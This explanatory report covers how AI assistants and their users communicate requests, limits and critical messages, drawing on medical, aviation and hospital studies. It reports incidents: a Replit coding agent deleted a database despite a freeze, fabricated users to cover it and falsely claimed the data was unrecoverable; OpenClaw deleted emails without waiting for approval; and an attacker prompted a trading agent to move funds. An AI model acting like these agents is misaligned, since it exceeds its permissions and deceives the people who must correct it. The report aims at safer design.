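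The same line may be less effective in everyday use. Participants had already committed to their own answer, which itself encourages people to think critically about advice, and they saw the line only four times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it, and suggest that it may work best for new users or in short sessions. Earlier findings on disclaimers are also mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* cites some studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and another in which experienced users were often unaffected by them.

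### Rewriting a vague disclaimer

Suppose the mailbox vendor decides to keep sorting personal messages because customers want the feature. Its current disclaimer reads:

> The assistant can make mistakes. Please check important emails.

To improve it, the team needs to find out which task goes wrong, how it goes wrong, and what a busy person could do about it. The risk table supplies the task, which is sorting by importance. Tests and complaints show that the usual failure is an urgent message from someone the user has never answered. The check takes more work, because "look through the low-priority folder" could mean reading hundreds of newsletters. The team therefore adds a "New senders" list to the folder, which on a typical day holds about a dozen messages. Now it can write:

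> The system ranks messages mainly by how often you reply to the sender. Urgent messages from new senders may land in Low priority. Read the "New senders" list before you leave each day.

The secretary can do this check in a few minutes and can tell when she has finished. If the team had been unable to name any practical check, that would have suggested the feature needed redesigning. The product can also present the same fact elsewhere, in forms that suit what the user is doing at the time.

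| Where | What the user sees | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Sender Sort" in place of "Smart Inbox" | The assistant goes by who sent a message |
| First screen | "Your replies decide what goes to the top" | Ranking depends on past behaviour, and not on urgency |
| Example of failure | The allergy note in the low-priority folder | Which messages are at risk, and why |
| Standing disclaimer | The rewritten text above | What to check, and when |
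| Notice at the moment of risk | "4 unread messages are from new senders", when she archives the folder | The check is due now |

She sees the notice in the last row only when she can still act on it. Bo and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chatbots, showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high, but they did not test it.

Specific statements also have drawbacks. Users may take a list of known failures as complete and be less careful about everything else, and they won't read a long list. Someone also has to review the wording with every update. If the vendor installs a new model that does read messages for urgency, a secretary who follows the old disclaimer will check the wrong dozen emails. Bo and colleagues tested only a general disclaimer, so their study doesn't show whether a specific one changes what people do. The vendor could find out by giving each version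 to half of its new users, placing an urgent message from an unfamiliar sender in the low-priority folder, and counting how many people in each group find it by the end of the day.

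## Making sure the request is understood

A secretary who knows exactly what her AI assistant can do may still get the wrong result if it misunderstands what she wants. When she types "tidy my inbox", the assistant has to notice that the request is ambiguous, then either ask what she means or choose an interpretation. Before it changes anything, it can restate the goal, show her a plan and let her correct both. It will still act on any misunderstanding that these steps don't catch.

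### The Oxford study

The clearest measurement of how much information can be lost between a person and a capable system comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. They asked participants which health service the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions had led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right service for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 answers.

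When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right service less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right service about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

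Part of the loss occurred when users described their symptoms to the model. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 65.7% to 73.2% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

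More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed as their own answer, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

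The models date from 2024, and participants were reading about symptoms they did not have. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long lists. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap in choosing a service, which doesn't have this scoring problem, was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

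Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A chatbot that waits for users to volunteer the right facts relies on knowledge they may not have.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context together do not settle which actions the user wants. By this definition, a system can't tell from the wording alone whether a request is underspecified. For example, "Send the form to Sam" is clear in a school with one Sam but not in a school with two.

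People leave fairly predictable things out of their requests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between one such agent and three junior researchers, and compared the first and last versions of 203 questions. In 176 cases, the last version contained information missing from the first. The missing information included a limit such as a time period or a population in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. They then removed such details from standard test questions, for example by replacing the drug class "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", and gave both versions to three agents.

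The answers to the vaguer questions met fewer of the original question's requirements, especially when a limit or a technical term was missing. However, their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not show a user that the report had answered a different question from hers. The agents usually gave no sign that they had detected missing information. When they did detect it, they were more likely to state an assumption and carry on than to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this behavior to training, which mainly teaches language models to answer questions rather than to judge when they need more information.

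In ordinary chats, users often have to correct misunderstandings themselves. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations from two chatbot services. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and reworded an earlier request in another 5%. On one service, the chance that a user would do either was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% straight after a turn in which they had already done so.

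Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models clarify three times less often than people, but this compares models with users, who have a different role. In a third set of conversations, people played the assistant and also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. Users corrected these human assistants in only 3% of their own turns. The tasks differed between the datasets, so the human assistants may have had clearer requests. Still, asking few questions is a problem only where misunderstandings are common.

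Misreadings seem to be common in programming. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes real coding sessions in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Some of those users must have changed their minds or found a bug, so the 46% doesn't measure misreadings alone.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents detect a problem in a task before acting. Each of its 263 pairs has one task the agent should carry out and another version with a single change that should make it stop or ask, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half. On average, the models succeeded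 on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped or asked.

### When a question is worth asking

A system that asked about every possible ambiguity would be exhausting to use. Shaikh and colleagues suggest deciding when to ask by weighing costs and probabilities, an approach that Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek applied to spoken dialogue systems in 2000. A simple version needs four quantities:

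- p is the chance that the system's preferred reading of the request is wrong.
- L is the cost of acting on a wrong reading.
- q is the chance that a question would put a wrong reading right.
- c is the cost of asking.

If the system acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user always loses c, and the question fails to correct a wrong reading with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is better when this second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to q × p × L > c.

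Suppose the secretary asks for letters to parents about "the museum trip", and the school has two museum trips this term. The assistant guesses wrong one time in ten (p = 0.1), and a wrong guess leads to an hour of rework (L = 60 minutes). A clarifying question would prevent 80% of the wrong guesses (q = 0.8) and take half a minute to answer (c = 0.5). Asking therefore avoids an average of q × p × L = 4.8 minutes of rework, almost ten times the time it takes to answer. The expected loss is 6 minutes without the question and 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 60 = 1.7 minutes with it, so asking saves 4.3 minutes on average.

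Suppose she asks for a list of names in alphabetical order, and the assistant doesn't know whether to sort by first name or surname. If it guesses wrong, she can have the list sorted again in half a minute. With the other values unchanged, q × p × L is 0.04 minutes, or about two seconds, so the assistant should sort the list and let her say if the order is wrong.

### Testing the rule

The calculation depends on numbers that a real system may not have. The table changes one value at a time in the letters example.

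| Situation | p | L (minutes) | q | c (minutes) | q × p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.8 | Ask |
| The question interrupts other work | 0.1 | 60 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.8 | Don't ask |
| The question is vague | 0.1 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Don't ask |
| The system underestimates p | 0.005 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 | Don't ask, which is a mistake |

Half a minute is a fair estimate of c only if the user is still at the screen and thinking about the task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers interrupted on screen needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover if they were fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were doing architecture or security work. A secretary may recover faster than a programmer, but the same question clearly takes less of the user's time straight after the request than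 20 minutes later. An agent should therefore look for ambiguities before it starts, and ask about them together.

The value of q depends on how the system words the question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models instructed to ask for clarification either did so for every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. For example, "Can you tell me more about the trip?" might bring an answer about the coach, while "Is this the Year 7 trip or the Year 9 trip?" will almost certainly establish which trip the user means. The paper proposes training models with a reward for useful questions, measured by how much more probable the correct answer becomes once the user's reply is included. But no wording will help if the user doesn't know the answer, so it is more useful to ask a patient whether her headache came on suddenly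 than to ask which of her symptoms are important.

The hardest value to obtain is p. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that makes an agent rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and ask for clarification whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. A single threshold doesn't account for what is at stake. Rearranging the rule shows that a question is worthwhile when p exceeds c ÷ (q × L), which is about 1% for the letters. For the list of names, it is 125%, so no level of uncertainty would justify a question.

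The ratings must also be accurate, and the evidence is discouraging. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly failed to detect gaps. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict from a user's message alone how the user would respond next, including whether a correction would follow. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then used its forecasts to tell a small language model when to ask, which raised that model's score on a test of 1,740 requests to 54%, while unaided models averaged 23%. However, the researchers built the test from requests that similar forecasting models had predicted correctly and with most confidence, so the method would probably do worse on ordinary requests. A product team may do better to estimate p from its own records, by counting how often users correct or undo each kind of request.

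Small errors in p matter most when L is large. If a wrong reading would take ten hours to repair, asking is worthwhile when p is above about 0.1%, and none of these studies suggests that a system can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. L may also be impossible to measure in minutes, as with the parent's note about an allergy. For steps like these, the designer should either set the system in advance to always check with the user or remove its ability to take them. The model may not take L into account. Liu and colleagues found that agents stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only involved reporting information, although agents that took L into account should have been more careful in the first group.

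### Restating the goal and showing a plan

OpenAI's Operator bought a journalist $31 eggs when he had asked it only to find cheap ones. The misreading is easy to understand, because a person who says "find me a taxi" usually wants the taxi to come.

Restating the goal would have exposed the problem if the AI had included the part in doubt, for example by saying "I'll order the cheapest dozen I can find and charge your saved card". This is similar to a readback, but less strict. In a readback, the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it before anyone acts.

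A plan preview adds the main steps and their limits. The mailbox assistant might show the secretary this:

> I'll shorten your inbox without deleting anything. I'll archive 4,100 newsletters and notices more than a year old, and leave every message from an individual where it is. I'm assuming you no longer need last year's exam board notices. Nothing will move until you press Start.

The sentence about the exam board is probably the most valuable, because it contains a decision she didn't know she had left open. A list of all 4,100 subject lines would be more complete, but she wouldn't read it.

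Software developers say they want something similar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 57% of surveyed developers watched their coding agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Developers also stepped in because the approach was wrong or overcomplicated (54%) or because the agent had changed more than they requested (51%). They wanted agents to pause and check with them at similar points. A plan could reveal each of these problems before the work begins, but a survey of preferences can't show that it would prevent them.

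A stated assumption is useful to the user if she sees it while it is still easy to change. In three of four comparisons in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed anything missing. The agents may have noticed gaps only in the vaguest questions, which would explain the difference. But in every case, the agent stated its assumption and went on to deliver a finished report, so nobody had a chance to object.

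*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay, argues that users should approve an outcome before they approve any operations. People give agents tasks, but most safeguards check single commands, and a series of harmless-looking commands can add up to a disaster. Huang imagines a log of 47 approvals that doesn't show what they lead to. Some programming tools already ask the user to agree on the desired end state before the agent writes any code. The essay does not test whether this works, but the idea fits the Operator case, where the journalist would surely have rejected "a dozen eggs on their way to your door" as an outcome.

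A plan can't cover a reason to stop that emerges only after the agent has begun work, as happened in 97 of the 263 pairs that Liu and colleagues wrote. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Agents should therefore finish their look-ups and checks before they make the first change. That alone won't be enough, because in 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent had already received the relevant information and carried on. The booking system could block the cancellation of a flight until the agent holds a replacement seat.

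### Accepting corrections

When a user answers a question or corrects a plan, their request is spread over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models cope with this. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, and split each into smaller pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once.

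The models could still do the tasks, but they became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and setting, and compared good runs with bad ones. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that first attempt after the user had contradicted it. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

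These users were simulated, and the Oxford study gives reason to be wary of simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on each scenario bore no relation to real people's scores. Laban and colleagues argue that their simulation probably understates the problem, because their users always eventually supplied everything the model needed. But it may also overstate the problem, since few people reveal their wishes one fact at a time.

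The finding also affects the asking rule, which assumes that a question does no harm. In the letters example, asking saved 4.3 minutes on average. If the extra exchange spoiled about another 7% of the tasks, and each spoiled task wasted an hour, that would cancel the saving.

In the study, GPT-4o scored 59.1% on four of the tasks when it received the instruction in pieces. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised this to 76.6%. The model scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces together in a new conversation, without its earlier answers to mislead it. This suggests that after a correction, a system may do better to write out the whole request again, show it to the user and start afresh from that version. For the secretary, the new request might read "Letters to parents about the Year 9 museum trip, one page, with a reply slip". The system can keep the earlier messages for her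 to consult without passing them to the model.

### Why a typed prohibition is not a limit

In July 2025, an entrepreneur was building software with a coding agent from Replit, a programming platform. According to Huang's summary of Fortune's report, the entrepreneur typed his key constraints in capital letters, and the agent performed well for eight days. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records of company executives, made up 4,000 users to cover the damage, and falsely told him that the data could not be recovered. Wang and colleagues write that an explicit freeze on code and actions was in force, and that the agent later reported that it had deleted the database "without permission".

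The user had already said what he wanted, so a clearer request would not have solved this problem. His instruction to freeze changes became part of the text from which the model generates its next action, along with the task, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier commands. Prohibiting a command makes the model less likely to generate it, and writing the prohibition in capital letters may help further. But if the model generates the command anyway, the instruction cannot block it, and the database will carry it out if the account has permission to delete.

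The model also has to interpret the prohibition, like any other part of the request. Someone who declares a freeze may mean that nothing should change, while the model may treat a command that appears to repair a fault as an exception. An agent can also lose a typed prohibition from its memory. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told another agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. OpenClaw's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting her messages.

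An enforced limit works outside the model. If the agent's account can only read the database, the database will reject a delete command however the model came to generate it. Replit's customer needed a freeze switch that withdrew the agent's permission to make changes. An interface could offer one when it detects a typed prohibition:

> You've asked me not to change anything. I can follow that instruction, but I could still make a mistake. Would you like to switch to read-only mode, so that no command can change the database?

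Such a question easily meets the asking rule, since it takes seconds to answer, while a lost database could take days to rebuild. The ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, should do the switching and display the result.

Enforced limits are blunt. A read-only agent can't fix the bug the user wanted fixed, and no permission setting can express "keep the letters friendly" or "don't bother the head teacher". Most of what people want from an assistant will have to remain an instruction that the model may misread. Designers should identify the few prohibitions whose breach would cause serious harm, enforce those, and make sure users can tell which of their instructions the system enforces.

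## Fixed protocols for critical messages

A secretary and her AI assistant can settle the details of a letter in ordinary conversation, because a misunderstanding wastes only a few minutes and either of them can raise an unforeseen point. Conversation works badly for communicating an altitude, a drug dose or an order to stop. These messages recur in similar form, one wrong detail can cause serious harm, and the receiver may have only seconds to act. Professionals who send them use a protocol that specifies in advance what the message must contain and how the receiver must respond.

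A protocol also relies less on the sender's judgement about what to mention. Patients in the Oxford study left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered, and a form with a space for each critical fact would have prompted them. But a form covers only what its designers thought of, so it suits a small number of predictable messages, and even those need a space for anything unusual.

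The table shows what a protocol specifies. One example is an air traffic controller passing an aircraft to the next controller, and the other is an invented protocol for the eye clinic's assistant to follow when a patient texts that she has suddenly lost vision.

| Element | Air traffic control | Eye clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The controller now responsible for the aircraft | The assistant |
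| Receiver | One aircraft, named by its call sign | The duty nurse, by name |
| Required fields | Call sign, who to call next, radio frequency | Patient, phone number, symptom, when it began |
| Standard words | "Contact" means call the next controller; "monitor" means listen without calling | "Emergency" means that someone must phone the patient now |
| Acknowledgement | The pilot repeats the frequency and call sign | The nurse enters the patient's name and what she will do |
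| Time limit | The controller calls again if the pilot doesn't answer | After five minutes, the software phones the duty doctor |
| Whose instruction prevails | A collision-avoidance alert overrides the controller | The nurse overrides the assistant |

A team can choose the required fields by asking the people who do the work which omissions would be dangerous. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used severity ratings from 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India to weight each item in an instruction from 0 to 1. Call signs, runways and altitudes received a weight of 1, and radio frequencies received 0.4.

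### Readback, step by step

*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example of a readback. The controller says "Aircraft 123, contact Kansas City Center on 125.46", and the pilot replies "twenty-five forty-six, Aircraft 123". The controller compares the reply with the instruction and corrects any difference. If the reply is right, the pilot changes frequency, calls the next controller and gives the aircraft's altitude. The comparison is the weak point because the controller stays silent whether the readback is correct or he has missed an error.

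Lennertz and colleagues analysed ten hours of Kansas City radio traffic from June 2016, in which controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots made nine readback errors (0.77%), and controllers failed to correct two of them. Eight of the nine errors concerned a radio frequency, which controllers in a later survey considered less critical than an altitude. A 1993 study of similar traffic found an error rate of 0.76%, with 11% of errors left uncorrected.

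The detection rate is much less certain than the error rate. Controllers missed two of nine errors, or 22%, but with so few errors the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 60%. In an earlier study of ten US airport towers, they missed seven of 19, or 37%. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) lists uncorrected readback errors as one cause of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Pilots also skip part of the procedure, and a controller can't check an item that a pilot leaves out. In Kansas City, 74% of pilots' acknowledgements were full readbacks with a full call sign.

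Airlines and air traffic services have begun to send routine instructions as text. A pilot can't mishear a written frequency and can look at it again later. But Lennertz and colleagues point out that controllers can still send the wrong message and pilots can still misread what they receive. Written messages between a person and an AI system have the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Can software check a readback?

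The EU-funded HAAWAII project developed a Readback Error Detection Assistant as its main application, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2023) reports that the assistant caught 71 of 87 readback errors (82%) in test data. DLR compares this with 40–60% for people, but puts a question mark beside the comparison. The assistant also raised 145 false alarms in 2,200 correct readbacks, so 67% of its alarms were false.

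That share would probably be higher in normal use. The test data contained about one error for every 25 correct readbacks, while the Kansas City recordings contained one error in every 130 instructions. If the assistant performed equally well at the Kansas City rate, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real error it caught, and controllers might soon start ignoring it.

Language models cannot yet reliably judge whether a readback is safe. Chang and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 constructed pairs of instructions and readbacks. Without special prompting or training, the models were right 71% to 79% of the time. Because 700 of the readbacks were wrong, a program that rejected every one would have scored 70%. Three small models reached 93% to 95% after training on similar examples. The models had particular trouble with missing conditions, as when "climb to FL350 after RIVER"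 is read back as "climb to FL350". The two versions share most of their words, but a pilot following the shorter one could climb too early.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% accuracy for a system that combines a language model with a small classifier and can flag kinds of exchange that were not in its training data. Both teams used at least partly artificial readbacks, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results do not show readiness for live traffic. Teams that plan to have one AI model check another's messages should expect the same difficulty with dropped conditions and test for it.

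### Structured handoffs in hospitals

The best-known evidence that a fixed form can reduce harm comes from handoffs between doctors at shift changes. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied nine children's hospital units in the United States and Canada that adopted the I-PASS form. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises what she has heard, which is a looser kind of readback.

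At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Nurses searched patient records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each suspected error without knowing which period it came from.

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

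No hospital kept its old method throughout as a comparison, so other improvements in care during those 18 months could explain part of the change. The researchers started the programme in three waves of hospitals, which makes it less likely that a single outside event was responsible. Injuries that doctors judged unpreventable stayed at about 3 per 100 admissions, as expected if the programme worked by preventing mistakes. But the nurses who searched for errors knew whether the programme had started, which may have affected how they searched.

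Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. The study also cannot show how much the form contributed, because the hospitals introduced it together with workshops, simulations, observation by senior staff and a publicity campaign.

The later paper *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports that 70% of the 54 staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved. Yet rates of readmission, infection and other complications did not change significantly between the 1,012 patients treated before the programme and the 972 treated afterwards. Those outcomes may depend too little on handoffs to reveal a benefit, but the staff's approval of the form doesn't show that patients benefited.

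Staff also gradually stop using a form once the campaign ends. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a hospital where an electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. Software has an advantage here because it can block a message that has an empty field.

### When instructions conflict

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft by radio and issues instructions to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

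On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Russian crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had told either crew. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet lower, and all 71 people on board died.

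Either instruction would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. With TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended, while the controller's instructions alone would have kept the Boeing level, well above the Russian jet. The German investigators found that international rules, national rules and operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what to do. The Russian crew's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid.

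The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, then made the rule explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, and must tell the controller they are doing so. After that, the controller must not tell the crew to change the aircraft's path until they report that the conflict is over.

AI designers should decide in advance whether a person or an automated system takes priority when the two conflict. TCAS deserves priority because it has one narrow task, reacts faster than a controller and coordinates with the other aircraft. An agent tidying a mailbox has no such advantage over the secretary who tells it to stop, so it should stop. Designers should also decide what an agent does when two people give it contradictory orders, for example when a receptionist wants appointments moved and a manager wants them cancelled.

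### "Level off, level off"

TCAS also shows that the wording of an alert can affect safety. An earlier version used the alert "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't specify this, and pilots had to read the required rate from an instrument. Some increased their rate instead and flew towards the other aircraft. The next version, 7.1, replaced the alert with "Level off, level off".

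The new phrase names the action, and a pilot can tell when she has completed it. The engineers also simplified the action. The old alert could call for any of several rates, while the new one always means level flight. The same approach would help an AI assistant whose users say "clear" or "tidy". The designer could reserve "archive" and "delete" for two different actions, give each word the same meaning on every screen, and avoid "process" or "handle" in any message about an action that users can't undo. If one word still has to cover several actions, the designer should consider removing some of them.

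### A handoff from an agent to a person

An agent that can't finish a task has to pass it to someone who may have been doing other work for an hour. Suppose the clinic's assistant is moving Dr Osei's appointments and finds too few free slots for all of them. If it writes "I've moved most of the appointments, but a few need your attention", the receptionist would have to investigate before she could act. A message with five fixed fields would give her most of what she needs.

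| Field | What the assistant sends | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move Dr Osei's 31 appointments next week to other doctors. Cancel none. | The assistant has been pursuing the wrong goal |
| Done | Moved 24 to Dr Lind. All 24 patients have had a text with the new time. | She repeats work, or doesn't know that patients have heard |
| Not done | 7 appointments are still in Dr Osei's diary. Those patients don't know the doctor is away. | She takes "most" to mean "all that matter" |
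| Uncertain | I can't see clinical notes, so I don't know who needs to be seen urgently. | She assumes someone has checked |
| Decision needed | Dr Lind has 3 places left. By 4 p.m. today, ask a clinician which patients should have them, and what to do about the other 4. I'll change nothing until you reply. | The task stalls, or the assistant guesses |

The ordinary software around the model should fill in "Done" and "Not done" from the booking system's records, because a language model can write a plausible but false entry for any field. Replit's agent, for example, gave a customer a false account of whether he could recover his data. "Uncertain" is harder to fill reliably, because the model may not recognise what it doesn't know, but the software can at least list the records that the assistant could not open. On a phone that previews only one line of a message, "Decision needed" should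 come first.

The receptionist's reply also needs a fixed form, because clicking "OK" doesn't show that she understood the message. If she has to select three names for the remaining places, the assistant can read them back with the new times before it moves anyone.

The evidence for this form is indirect, since the I-PASS study tested conversations between doctors with the same training. The closest test with an AI agent is in *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Its agent kept a structured record of what each participant could do, knew and had the authority to decide, and used that record to choose when to ask for help. Sixteen people planning trips reached 86.7% accuracy with this agent and 72.7% with an ordinary assistant. But the agent also took over planning the work, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of structured messages. The trips were also imaginary, so the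 stakes were much lower than in treating glaucoma.

### Signals to bystanders

Any signal a driverless car gives a pedestrian has to make sense to her without training. She has never agreed to a protocol with the car, can't ask what it will do, and may not have noticed that it has no driver.

In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) distinguish signals about a machine's current state, its reasons and its next action. A warning light might show that a cleaning robot has a fault, while a path projected on the floor shows where the robot will go. The designer has to choose when to signal and through which sense. People can easily miss lights in a cluttered place or sounds in a noisy one, so important signals may need both. The paper proposes a way to organise these choices but doesn't measure their effect on safety. Li, Chiossi and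 colleagues also question whether findings about vehicles apply to household or humanoid robots.

A car's movement is itself a signal to pedestrians. In a 2016 experiment at Stanford University, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. Most pedestrians who met the car crossed much as they normally would, and had trouble mainly when it moved forward unexpectedly. Braking early and visibly may therefore give pedestrians most of the information they need.

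Extra displays can make vehicles easier to understand, but people may come to trust the displays too much. Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people cross a virtual road repeatedly in front of automated vehicles, some of which lit a display when they were giving way. In two trials, the display lit up but the vehicle did not stop, and some participants walked into its path. The participants faced no physical danger and learned the signal over dozens of crossings in one session, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen on a street. It does show that a display must not be able to signal that a vehicle is giving way unless the vehicle is braking. A vehicle should also signal only its own behaviour, with a message such as "Stopping", because "Safe to cross" also makes a claim about traffic it doesn't control, such as a cyclist overtaking it.

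### How protocols fail

People can repeat a message perfectly and still misunderstand it. On 2 January 2024, a controller at Tokyo's Haneda airport told the crew of a coast guard aircraft that they were number one and should taxi to a holding point beside the runway. The crew read back both items correctly, so software that compared the readback with the instruction would have found no error. The crew then entered the runway, where a landing airliner struck their aircraft, killing five of the six people on it. According to Deng and colleagues, the crew mistook their place in the departure queue for permission to enter the runway.

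Readback also can't catch an error in the original message, because an accurate readback repeats the error. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of incidents in which Kansas City controllers lost contact with an aircraft. In 14% of these incidents, the controller had given the wrong frequency. In another 22%, the controller had never told the pilot to change frequency, so there was nothing to read back.

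An AI model may also read back a request correctly and then generate a different command. If the clinic's assistant composes its readback from the receptionist's words, "I'll clear Dr Osei's diary for next week" will sound right whether it is about to move the appointments or cancel them. The software should instead build the readback from the command waiting to run, and look up the details independently: "Cancel 31 appointments, Monday to Friday. Text 31 patients. Move none." The receptionist can then check what the booking system is about to do.

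## Showing what the system is doing

A readback lets the receptionist check an action before it starts. Once the clinic's assistant is working, she has to keep track of it, often while answering the phone. She should be able to tell at a glance which mode the assistant is in, who is in control, what it has done, what it will do next, and what is waiting. When she lost Dr Osei's appointments, she didn't know that a manager had changed the mode.

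People have also been harmed because they didn't know the other things. Wang and colleagues describe a woman in Portland whose Alexa speaker recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The couple learned of this only when the employee told them. In another case, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and prompted the agent to move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until cryptocurrency worth about $106,200 had left the wallet.

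"Waiting" covers both actions the agent has scheduled and questions it needs answered before it can continue. A user who overlooks a scheduled action may be unable to stop it in time. If she overlooks a question, she may come back after an hour to find that the agent has done nothing.

### Automation surprise

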